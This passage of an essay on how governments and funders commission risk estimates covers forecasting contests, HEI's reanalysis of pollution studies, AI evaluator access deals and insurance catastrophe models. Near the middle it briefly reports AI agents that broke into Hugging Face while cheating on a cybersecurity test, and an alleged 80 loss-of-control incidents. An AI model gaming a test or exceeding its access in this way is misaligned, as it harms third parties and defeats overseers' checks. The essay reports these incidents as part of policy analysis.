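|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.902 | −0.470 |
| 10% (her belief) | 0.910 | −0.325 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −0.441 |

The forecaster scores best under both rules by reporting what she believes, but the rules penalize errors differently. The Brier score penalizes her five times as much for saying 30% as for saying 1%, while the logarithmic score penalizes 1% more because it depends on the ratio between her belief and her report. A commissioner who cares about the difference between a 10% and a 1% chance of disaster has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

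A forecaster who gives zero probability to even one outcome that then occurs gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, so FluSight cut the score off at −10. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* points out that with this cutoff the rule is no longer proper. A score of −10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a forecaster who considers an outcome less likely than that loses nothing by reporting zero.

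### The dispute over FluSight's score

FluSight had a larger problem with its scoring rule. Teams divided their probability among bins, for example one for each possible peak week. The organisers gave credit for the probability in the correct bin and in nearby bins, within one week for timing and within half a percentage point for the level of illness. The logarithm of this total was called the multibin logarithmic score. The organisers argued that a near miss was good enough for practical purposes. The tolerance also made the score less sensitive to later corrections in the surveillance data.

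Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*, showed how a team could exploit the tolerance. Suppose a team believes that the peak is equally likely to come in week 3, 4 or 5. If it reports one-third for each, it gets credit for all its probability when the peak comes in week 4, but for only two-thirds in the other cases. Its expected score is

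⅓ × ln ⅔ + ⅓ × ln 1 + ⅓ × ln ⅔ = −0.270.

If the team instead hides its uncertainty and claims to be certain of week 4, the peak will fall within one week of its forecast in all three cases, and its score will rise to ln 1 = 0, the maximum.

To see how much this mattered, Bracher took the national forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016–17 and adjusted each one to maximise its expected score. The average score improved for all seven quantities. For illness one week ahead, it rose from −0.30 to −0.19, equivalent to raising the typical probability within the tolerated range from 74% to 83%. The adjusted forecasts had spikes with gaps between them, and Bracher thought them unlikely to be of use to health officials. He doubted that anyone had gamed the score on purpose, but modellers routinely tune their methods to the score they will face, so they could have come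 to produce such forecasts without noticing.

The organisers agreed with Bracher's observations about the score in *Reply to Bracher* (Reich, Osthus and colleagues, 2019), though they called evaluating forecasts in real-time surveillance "a complicated business". FluSight used the multibin score until its 2018–19 edition and then switched to the ordinary logarithmic score, still with the cut-off at −10. Bracher could run his test only because the teams' forecasts were public, which is a strong argument for requiring that the forecasts of any commissioned risk model also be public.

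### Why a single prize rewards exaggeration

If only the top scorer gets paid, entrants can gain by misreporting their beliefs, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose 20 entrants all believe that an event has a 10% chance and report that. They tie, and a random draw gives each a 5% chance of the prize. If one of them reports 11% instead, she will have the best score if the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 10%. Reporting 9% would raise it to 90%, because she would win if the event did not happen.

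The others can reason in the same way, so the reports move to the extremes. They settle when, for example, 18 entrants report 0% and two report 100%. Each of the 18 then has a 90% / 18 = 5% chance of winning, and each of the two has a 10% / 2 = 5% chance, so nobody gains by switching to the other forecast. Anyone who returned to an honest 10% could not win, so the commissioner receives no reports of 10%, even though all 20 entrants believe that is the right figure.

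In this example the average of the 20 reports is still exactly 10%. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which a simple average of distorted forecasts was more accurate than an average of honest ones, under certain assumptions about what the forecasters know. The paper argues in response that better ways of combining forecasts exist and can take advantage of honest reports. Averaging doesn't help a commissioner who wants to hire the winner or use only the winning model.

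Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. The organisers had therefore paid for his effort to outguess other entrants as well as for his knowledge of basketball.

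### Remedies and their cost

The most direct remedy is to pay every entrant in proportion to a proper score. If CDC had divided $75,000 into 20 shares of $3,750 and multiplied each by the entrant's Brier score (scaled so that 1 is perfect), a forecaster who believed 10% would expect $3,412 for reporting 10% and $3,262 for reporting 30%. The extra $150 for honesty would not fund much research. Witkowski and colleagues add that one large prize attracts more publicity and requires fewer payments.

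*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) describes a way to correct forecasters' reports without changing the competition. It models forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival, and finds that they typically exaggerate their probabilities towards zero or one. A decision-maker who knows this can infer a more reasonable probability from the reported one, but the correction depends on how much each forecaster wants to win, which the decision-maker usually has to guess. The analysis also gives organisers a reason to encourage cooperation between forecasters.

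Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. They therefore use a lottery. With n entrants, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

Take the 20 entrants again, and suppose that one reports 30% while the rest report 10%. If the event happens, her Brier score is 0.51 against 0.19 for the others, and her chance of winning rises from 5% to 6.6%. If it does not happen, she scores 0.91 against 0.99, and her chance falls to 4.6%. Since she believes that the event has a 10% chance, her overall chance is

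0.1 × 6.6% + 0.9 × 4.6% = 4.8%,

which is less than the 5% she would have had by telling the truth.

The drawback is that the prize often goes to someone other than the best forecaster. Even a perfect forecaster can't have more than a 2/n chance of winning, or 10% among 20 entrants. When there are many independent events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and award the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows, but this may take a very large number of events.

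*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many events a contest needs to identify a good forecaster. It measures accuracy as one minus the average squared gap between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities. With 20 entrants, lotteries designed to encourage honest reports need about 70,000 yes-or-no events to pick, with 95% confidence, someone whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. If everyone reported honestly without that incentive, the organiser could choose the highest scorer after about 1,200 events. The paper also proposes a method that needs fewer events than the lotteries. It chooses the winner at random but strongly favours high total scores, while limiting how much any single report can change anyone's chances. The number of events it needs grows only as fast as in the honest case,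 but forecasters' reports may differ slightly from their beliefs.

These formulas assume independent events, but a bad week for flu in one region is usually followed by another and often accompanied by one in a neighboring region. A FluSight season, with its 1,276 short-term predictions, may therefore be too short even if forecasters report honestly, although the formulas suggest it is just long enough in that case. Witkowski and colleagues show that if all the events are copies of one another, no contest can reliably find the best forecaster, however many events there are. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) addresses how to choose a good forecaster when outcomes are linked.

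### Applying the design to AI risk

FluSight depends on outcomes that arrive every week, and only some parts of an AI risk model have such outcomes. In the invented example of criminals attacking firms, there are 200 attacks a year without AI, or about four a week. Several teams could forecast the weekly number in a common format, and within a year a commissioner could score their forecasts against a baseline and combine them.

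The success rate would take longer to measure. With 300 attacks a year, a 2% rate means six successes and a 3% rate means nine. The yearly count varies by two or three through chance, so the commissioner would have to wait a little over three years for the gap to reach twice the chance variation, and by then criminals would be using different AI systems.

The scores are close to useless for judging forecasts of a loss above $1 billion. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster reports 1 in 100,000, her expected Brier score worsens by about one millionth. Her expected logarithmic score worsens by 0.0036, which is still far too little to detect in a handful of cases. The guarantees for honest contests would not help either, because under them any forecaster within 0.1 of the best counts as good enough. Someone who reported 30% for events with a true chance of 1% would pass, with an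 average squared gap of 0.084. A commissioner who pays for estimates of such losses has to judge them mainly by something other than their score.

Even frequent outcomes have to be counted before forecasts of them can be scored. When CDC announced its prize, ILINet had been running in its current form since the 1997–98 season, so the agency could spend $75,000 on forecasts without first paying for a system to track flu-like illness. Much of the comparable evidence on criminal use of AI is in developers' private logs. A regulator that wanted a contest like FluSight for AI-assisted attacks would probably have to fund or require the reporting of attacks before offering a prize for predicting them.

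## Air pollution research paid for by government and the car industry

The companies that hold the logs of how criminals use AI have a financial interest in what those logs show. American research on car exhaust had a similar conflict of interest. Car makers had money for health studies but stood to lose from tighter limits, and critics could accuse the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which set the limits, of paying for the answers it wanted. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit founded in 1980, takes money from both the car makers and the EPA. Its charter, as quoted in an EPA summary of the institute's plans, is to conduct and evaluate research on the health effects of vehicle emissions and other pollutants.

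The Health Effects Institute (HEI) typically received half its funds from EPA and half from 28 makers and sellers of vehicles and engines, according to its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000). The average company therefore supplied less than 2% of the budget, so HEI could risk angering any one of them, but not EPA or the whole industry. EPOnline's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011) reports that EPA gave HEI $25 million in a single grant and that HEI had funded more than 250 studies by then. Participedia, an online collection of case studies, lists the American Petroleum Institute and the American Chemistry Council among HEI's other sponsors.

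### How HEI commissions a study

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) consults EPA, its industry sponsors and others on a strategic plan, then turns the needs in the plan into public requests for applications, according to a description of its federal funding on HigherGov, a database of government awards. HEI's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that researchers may first send an optional letter of intent, which helps the staff anticipate how many applications will arrive. Reviewers can't collaborate closely with anyone competing under the same request or work at that person's institution.

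HEI Energy (2020), an affiliate of the institute, describes the selection in more detail. A temporary panel ranks the applications, and a statistician may check the design of the best ones. The Research Committee then considers whether the highly ranked studies would form a coherent programme. The committee can ask a team to change its plan or budget before making a recommendation to the board of directors, which decides.

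The Research Committee also oversees each study until it ends. A separate Review Committee then evaluates the final report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. This separation is useful because people who have chosen a team and advised it for years may be reluctant to call its results weak. HEI Energy says it copied this structure from its parent.

In 2002 the Health Effects Institute (HEI) had to report that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada had found problems in the statistical model behind most studies that compared daily pollution with daily deaths. These included a large study that HEI had funded, the National Morbidity, Mortality, and Air Pollution Study. HEI responded with a special report that contained revised analyses of that study and of others that EPA had selected, along with commentaries by special panels.

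### Two studies that industry and Congress wanted checked

HEI's best-known commission concerned two studies of fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. In the Harvard Six Cities Study, published in 1993, Douglas Dockery and colleagues followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In the American Cancer Society (ACS) study, published in 1995, C. Arden Pope and colleagues followed 552,138 adults from 1982 to 1989 and found a 17% difference in death rates between the most and least polluted of the 50 cities for which they had data on fine particles.

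When the EPA used these results in 1997 to support new limits on fine particles, both studies came under intense scrutiny. Some critics suspected that the researchers had not fully accounted for smoking or lack of exercise, and so might have blamed pollution for deaths with other causes. Others objected that the studies used pollution measurements from only one to nine years, too few to show how pollution had changed over time.

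Industry representatives and members of Congress pressed EPA to get the data released, and EPA pressed Harvard and the ACS. The researchers had promised their participants confidentiality, so the two institutions instead asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organise an independent reanalysis and offered complete access to their data (Health Effects Institute, 2000, preface).

### How the reanalysts obtained the data

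In June 1997 HEI's board appointed a panel of nine experts to oversee the project. It excluded anyone who had been affiliated with either study. The panel asked teams for their qualifications rather than finished research plans, and thirteen teams from the United States, Canada and Europe applied. The panel narrowed the field to a few qualified teams, then looked for conflicts of interest on both sides of the dispute. It considered whether applicants had done research to support a position on the new limits, had worked closely with the original investigators, or had written part of EPA's review of the science. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

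In March 1998, HEI, its panel, the original investigators and Krewski's team signed an agreement that let Harvard and the ACS keep ownership of the data. The reanalysts had to work in a secure computing facility, could not pass the data to anyone else without written consent, and had to return or dispose of their copies after publication. HEI could show the records to its own peer reviewers under confidentiality agreements.

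These restrictions protected the participants' records, but HEI had insisted from the start on a complete public description of the methods, analyses and results. The original investigators had no part in conducting the reanalysis, but they could comment on the results, and HEI printed their comments at the end of the report.

The process took more than three years. Harvard made its request in April 1997, the parties signed the agreement eleven months later, and HEI published the report in July 2000.

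### What they tested and found

Krewski's team first repeated the original calculations, while auditors checked a sample of the data. The auditors found a few errors in how the original investigators had coded or included participants, but correcting these made no material difference.

The table shows relative risk, the death rate at the highest pollution level divided by the rate at the lowest. The last column converts each reanalysed result to a pollution difference of 10 micrograms per cubic metre, assuming that each additional microgram multiplies the death rate by the same factor.

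| Study | Difference in fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | Original relative risk | Relative risk in reanalysis | Additional deaths per 10 micrograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 18.6 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 14% |
| ACS | 24.5 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 7% |

The reanalysis barely changed either result, and the Six Cities estimate is still twice the ACS estimate. A regulator calculating how many lives a new limit would save could therefore get roughly twice as many using Six Cities as using ACS, even though both studies had been replicated.

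Replication shows that the original investigators calculated correctly, but their critics had mostly attacked the choice of model, so Krewski and colleagues tried many alternatives. Adding physical activity, lung function and marital status changed the results little. They could not audit the ACS pollution measurements, so they built a new dataset from historical records, which gave essentially the same result. The association between particles and mortality tended to be stronger among people who had not finished high school.

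Other changes to the models affected the results more. Fine particle levels fell during the Six Cities Study, and when the team included that decline in the model, the association with mortality dropped substantially but remained statistically significant. In the ACS data, the association also weakened when the model included sulphur dioxide, which was itself associated with mortality. A city that cut its fine particles but not its sulphur dioxide might therefore save fewer lives than expected from the original figures.

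The team also found that neighbouring cities tended to have similar pollution and mortality, which the original analyses had not allowed for. In an extreme case, 100 cities in groups of four identical neighbours would provide only as much information as 25 independent cities, and the true standard error would be twice the calculated one. Every correction the team tried reduced the estimated effect of pollution.

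Krewski and colleagues concluded that the deaths might be due to more than one pollutant. HEI's reviewers agreed, but warned that the corrections for neighbouring cities might have gone too far for pollutants that spread over whole regions, such as fine particles. They added that no single epidemiological study could establish that pollution causes deaths.

### How regulators used the evidence

HEI timed the reanalysis to inform EPA's next review of the limits, which the agency expected to complete in 2002. DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) says that the original ACS study played a central role in setting the American limits and in estimating the benefits of cleaner air worldwide. HEI published an extended analysis of the same participants in 2009. EPA thus relied on a study that had held up in HEI's reanalysis, but this doesn't prove that the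 reanalysis changed any decision.

When EPA tightened its limit on fine particles in 2024, it projected that the change would prevent 4,500 early deaths and bring net health benefits of up to $46 billion by 2032. Decades of jointly funded research did not keep the agency from announcing in January 2026 that it would stop estimating the economic value of such benefits for fine particles and ozone. It cited uncertainty about the figures. Human Rights Watch's *US Will Stop Considering Pollution’s Cost to Health* (2026) criticises the decision and notes that EPA still acknowledges that both pollutants contribute to premature deaths.

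### Doubts about HEI's independence

Early on, Congress asked its audit office, GAO, whether the arrangement worked. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) examined HEI's internal controls, the credibility of its research and its success in reducing disputes. At the time, 24 car and engine manufacturers were paying for HEI.

A sceptic could object that the sponsors help to set HEI's agenda. The car industry is consulted on the strategic plan, so it might steer HEI away from an awkward question without changing any results, and outsiders seldom notice when a study is never commissioned. EPA could do the same. HEI replies that it is governed by an independent board and has complete autonomy in setting its priorities and reaching its conclusions, whoever is paying. It also states in the reanalysis report that neither EPA nor its private sponsors had reviewed the contents.

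HEI's record is better evidence for this reply than its assurances are. The reanalysis confirmed findings that industry representatives had challenged, but it also reported the weaker associations and the role of sulphur dioxide, which complicated EPA's case for regulating fine particles. However, that project drew national attention, so it is little evidence of how HEI chooses among less prominent topics.

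Data was also an easier problem for HEI than money. The confidential records used in the reanalysis belonged to a university and a charity, which had good reason to want their findings vindicated, and car makers did not have to share their own records.

### The AI Safety Fund

The closest arrangement in AI is the AI Safety Fund. Leading developers and philanthropic donors set it up in late 2023 with a little over $10 million, less than half of EPA's 2011 grant to HEI. Its corporate backers were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum. The philanthropic donors included Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, and the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* also names the Patrick J. McGovern and Packard foundations. None of the listed funders is a government.

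An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, initially administered the AI Safety Fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has run the fund directly since then. The companies' association therefore now manages grants for independent research on their products. HEI has an independent board to limit its sponsors' influence, and the AI Safety Fund lost its nearest equivalent when Meridian closed.

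The fund has made two rounds of grants, which the grants directory Granted AI dates to November 2024 and December 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the recent projects were selected from more than 100 proposals. Earlier funding helped the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio pay for its Virology Capabilities Test, which addresses whether AI systems could help malicious people do dangerous laboratory work with viruses. The forum's *Latest from the FMF* also mentions tests related to bacterial weapons.

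These are capability tests, which supply only part of a risk model, and the fund's stated aims do not include estimating the likelihood of harm. The Forum now plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, so a team that needs several years of funding to build and update a risk model would probably have to seek it elsewhere, such as from foundations or public research agencies.

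### What data risk modellers need from AI companies

Money would not give such a team the data it needs. In the invented example of criminals attacking firms, usage records would help the modeller estimate how much AI had increased the number of attacks, and incident reports would help show how many succeeded.

The modeller would also need to know how often safeguards fail. If the share of malicious requests that a developer blocks falls from 95% to 90%, twice as many get through. Test results for unreleased systems would show how soon any of these figures might change.

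Public incident reports are a poor substitute for a company's records. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. California's attorney general later sued OpenAI, alleging that this was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the allegation is true, a modeller who had counted only well-publicised cases would have badly underestimated how often such incidents happened.

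Some outsiders had obtained private data before then. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that, for a later review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and supplied five passages that it had removed from the public version. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

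### The pledges to admit embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

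Anthropic first gave a METR team access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited categories of material, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, for example, needs permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

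OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo can see selected unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes these terms, welcomes the choice of assessors and argues that the access falls short of Altman's promise.

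Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

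Employees may hesitate to talk in any case. While the contracts were under negotiation, OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

### Who pays the evaluators

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In August 2026, METR reported roughly $71 million in new commitments over six months, about seven times the size of the AI Safety Fund. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

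Anthropic pays its other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On the day the companies announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, which HEI has combined since 1980.

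### What a risk modeller can learn from the reports

METR published a detailed report on Anthropic on 5 November. The work behind it began before the September pledge and was separate from it. Anthropic had shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

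A risk modeller could use that figure to judge how quickly estimates will go out of date, but could not check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risk.

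HEI let its peer reviewers examine the confidential Harvard and ACS records under the same duty of secrecy as Krewski's team, then publish their own judgement of the reanalysis. Anthropic could let a second evaluator check METR's conclusions in the same way, without making the evidence public.

Even that would not provide the numbers for the invented example. Apollo's task is to test claims about how OpenAI's models behave, not to count criminals or estimate losses, and Anthropic can remove customer data from METR's reports. A modeller outside these teams would still need the companies to release totals, such as the monthly number of blocked and successful misuse attempts, without revealing anything about individual customers.

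## Disaster and terrorism loss estimates commissioned by governments

Each year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack and requires many of the insurers that sell terrorism cover to estimate what they would lose in it. An outside firm collects the answers and gives the Treasury only aggregated, anonymous results, according to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), who propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Poorer countries have instead obtained disaster loss estimates through contracts that an international alliance helps them write. Both methods rely on catastrophe models, the insurance industry's usual tool for events too rare to predict from past claims.

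### How a catastrophe model turns an event into a loss

A catastrophe model has four parts. The hazard part lists possible events, with the yearly chance of each and its strength at every location. The exposure part records the property at those locations and its value. The vulnerability part converts the strength of an event into the share of the property's value that it destroys. The fourth part applies the insurance terms to work out who pays.

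A hypothetical town has 1,000 houses worth $20,000 each, 400 of them on low ground. A moderate flood puts half a metre of water into the low-lying houses. A severe flood puts two metres into those houses and half a metre into the rest. Half a metre of water destroys 10% of a house's value, and two metres destroys 50%. The government has promised to compensate the owners and has bought an insurance policy that covers its losses above $1 million, up to a payment of $3 million.

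| Flood | Chance per year | Loss on low ground ($ million) | Loss on high ground ($ million) | Total loss ($ million) | Insurer pays ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Severe | 1% | 4.0 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 3.0 |

The average loss is

0.04 × $0.8 million + 0.01 × $5.2 million = $84,000 a year,

of which the insurer pays $30,000 on average.

If the houses are weaker than the modeller thought, and two metres of water destroys 70% of their value, a severe flood would cost $6.8 million. The insurer would still pay $3 million, because it had already reached its limit, but the government's share would rise from $2.2 million to $3.8 million. A model that is good enough for the insurer may therefore not be good enough for the finance ministry.

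### The call for Malawi

The Global Risk Modelling Alliance helps ministries obtain their own models. It began with an agreement between the Insurance Development Forum, a partnership led by the insurance industry, and the finance ministers of 48 climate-vulnerable countries. The Forum said at the time that it wanted countries to have more ownership of their risk analysis. The German government provided the first €21 million, according to Insurance Day.

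The Global Risk Modelling Alliance acts only when a country asks for help. Its staff then work with local officials to define a project, find the missing data and models, and commission what is needed, according to the alliance's *Modelling for Risk Finance* (2024). PreventionWeb's *Launch of Madagascar's Global Risk Modelling Alliance programme* reports that the partners there wanted a risk profile covering cyclones, floods, red sandstorms and locust invasions. An insurer commissioning a model for its own use would probably have left out locusts. The partners also wanted a single database of hazards, exposure and past losses.

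The alliance issued its call for Malawi in 2026. PreventionWeb's *The Global Risk Modelling Alliance's (GRMA) Call for proposals for Malawi* says the call reflected gaps that the alliance had identified with its partners in the country. Universities, research institutes, insurance brokers, reinsurers and commercial modelling firms could bid alone or in a consortium, and the alliance strongly encouraged them to involve local organisations. It held a conference for interested bidders on 21 April and set a deadline of 19 May.

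fundsforNGOs, a website that summarises funding calls, lists the work as building risk models and assessment tools, integrating data, training institutions, and validating and calibrating the models. Bidders had to submit a technical and a financial proposal, and the evaluators considered price as well as technical quality and experience. According to the same summary, bidders needed an average turnover of at least €900,000 a year over three years. This protects Malawi against a contractor that goes bankrupt halfway through, but a small research group could probably bid only with a larger partner.

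The alliance relies on open software and shared data formats to hand over its models. Global Reinsurance reports that the models run on Oasis, an open platform that the insurance industry developed. The actuarial consultancy Milliman (2021) describes the platform planned for the alliance as free to use, so a ministry can run its model after the contractor leaves without paying for a licence. A common format should also let the ministry try another supplier's model on the same exposure data. Updating the model still requires trained staff, which is a good reason to include training in the contract.

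Defining the gaps with local partners takes time. Pakistan applied to the alliance in October 2022, and the call for proposals came out fourteen months later. The process took a year for Madagascar. A ministry can wait that long because houses and rivers change slowly.

### The US Treasury's yearly scenario

Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led insurers to withdraw terrorism cover. The programme requires certain insurers to offer this cover to businesses, and in return the government shares the largest losses. According to the US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the government pays nothing unless insured losses from terrorism exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance,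 and the government then pays 80% of its remaining losses. Payments by insurers and the government together stop at $100 billion a year.

Suppose an insurer collected $500 million in relevant premiums and an attack costs it $300 million. Its deductible is $100 million. The government pays 80% of the remaining $200 million, or $160 million, and the insurer pays $140 million in all. The Treasury may later recover its share through surcharges on commercial insurance.

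The Treasury has run an annual data call since 2016 to learn how large these bills could be, and responding has been compulsory since 2017. Insurers with less than $10 million in relevant premiums are exempt. Most of the questions concern premiums and policies, but in one part insurers estimate what a hypothetical attack would cost.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over a group of data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, they use malicious software to disable a large cloud computing provider. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings affected, and tells them to assume the cloud service returns within 168 hours. Insurers work out their losses, including property damage and disability claims, and divide them between themselves and the government.

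The Treasury thus specifies the hazard and leaves insurers to supply the exposure, the vulnerability and the insurance terms. This is sensible, because insurers know which buildings near the crash they cover but have no particular insight into what terrorists will do. However, the insurers' answers give only the size of the loss. A full risk model would also need the likelihood of the attack, which the Treasury doesn't ask for.

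Treasury published its notice, *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026), in the Federal Register on 25 March and gave insurers until 15 May to respond, about seven weeks. Carpenter and colleagues put the response rate at 90% or more, and cite an estimate of over 700 participating companies in 2017. Fewer companies work through the scenario, because the form for small insurers omits it, according to PolicyRisk's *Insurers, Time to Report Your 2025 Terrorism Coverage Data to Treasury*.

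It is also cheap for the government. Carpenter and colleagues report that the whole programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year when there are no attacks to pay for. Insurers also spend staff time responding. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Seeks Insurer Data on Terrorism Risk Program* gives the official estimate as 51,070 hours a year for about 1,015 respondents, or roughly 50 hours each. At $100 an hour, that would add $5.1 million a year.

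The Treasury needs the estimates to project what the programme might have to pay. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion, over twice the programme's $100 billion limit. A member of Congress deciding whether to keep that limit could learn from this figure that the programme would not cover most of the losses from a severe enough attack.

It is harder to know whether the estimates are right. Carpenter and colleagues say that the Treasury checks them each year against figures from the states, but the Treasury's 2026 report compares the premiums that insurers reported to the Treasury with those they reported to state regulators. This comparison can reveal missing policies, but not whether insurers have misjudged how much damage a burning plane would do to a data centre.

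The Treasury is setting up a research centre with the National Science Foundation that may produce better tools. It belongs to the foundation's programme of Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers, in which companies and public agencies normally pay membership fees to support university research on problems they share. Carpenter and colleagues expect the centre to develop modelling and underwriting tools for insurers and to improve the analysis of risk in government programmes. Small insurers could gain a great deal from such tools, but wide adoption would also mean that more insurers made their estimates in the same way.

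### Proposals to do the same for AI

Carpenter and colleagues want the government to write AI catastrophe scenarios and have insurers estimate the losses. Security planners already play out AI disasters in war games, such as exercises run by the research organisation RAND in which people lose control of an AI system. These games don't usually produce a systematic estimate of the damage, but insurers have the actuaries and computing power to make one. Lloyd's of London has run disaster scenarios for decades without a government order, but its 2023 exercises involved only 57 underwriting firms.

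Carpenter and colleagues also claim that underwriting would discourage exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The terrorism exercise does not do this, because an insurer that considers the Virginia attack absurd must still report what it would cost. A large figure could make the attack seem more credible than it is. To discourage exaggerated fears, the government would have to ask for probabilities as well.

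An earlier theoretical paper by Carpenter and different co-authors made a formal case for combining war games with underwriting. According to the essay's summary, the benefits would be very large even if the damage estimates were noisy, partly because people who think through a catastrophe also start to think about how to prevent it. For example, a safeguard might cost $50 million a year and halve the loss from an AI catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening each year. If insurers put the loss anywhere between $20 billion and $80 billion, the safeguard would prevent an average of $100 million to $400 million in losses a year, so it would be worth buying even at the lowest estimate.

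If the chance is 0.1% instead, the safeguard prevents only $10 million to $40 million a year and is not worth buying even at the highest estimate. The government could therefore decide despite a fourfold disagreement about the loss, but it would need to know whether the chance was closer to 1% or 0.1%, which insurers' answers to a terrorism-style data call would not help establish.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reinsurers, which insure other insurers, develop or commission models of AI catastrophes. It also calls on public and supervisory bodies to commission or prompt such work, and names the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority and the Council of Lloyd's. The scenarios would include harmful interactions among many AI agents and the failure of a supplier on which many companies depend. Trout,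 who in 2024 proposed paying experts for honest risk estimates, works for a company that specialises in AI insurance. His co-authors include employees of insurers, Moody's, Anthropic and OpenAI, so several of their employers could profit from a larger market for AI insurance or AI risk models.

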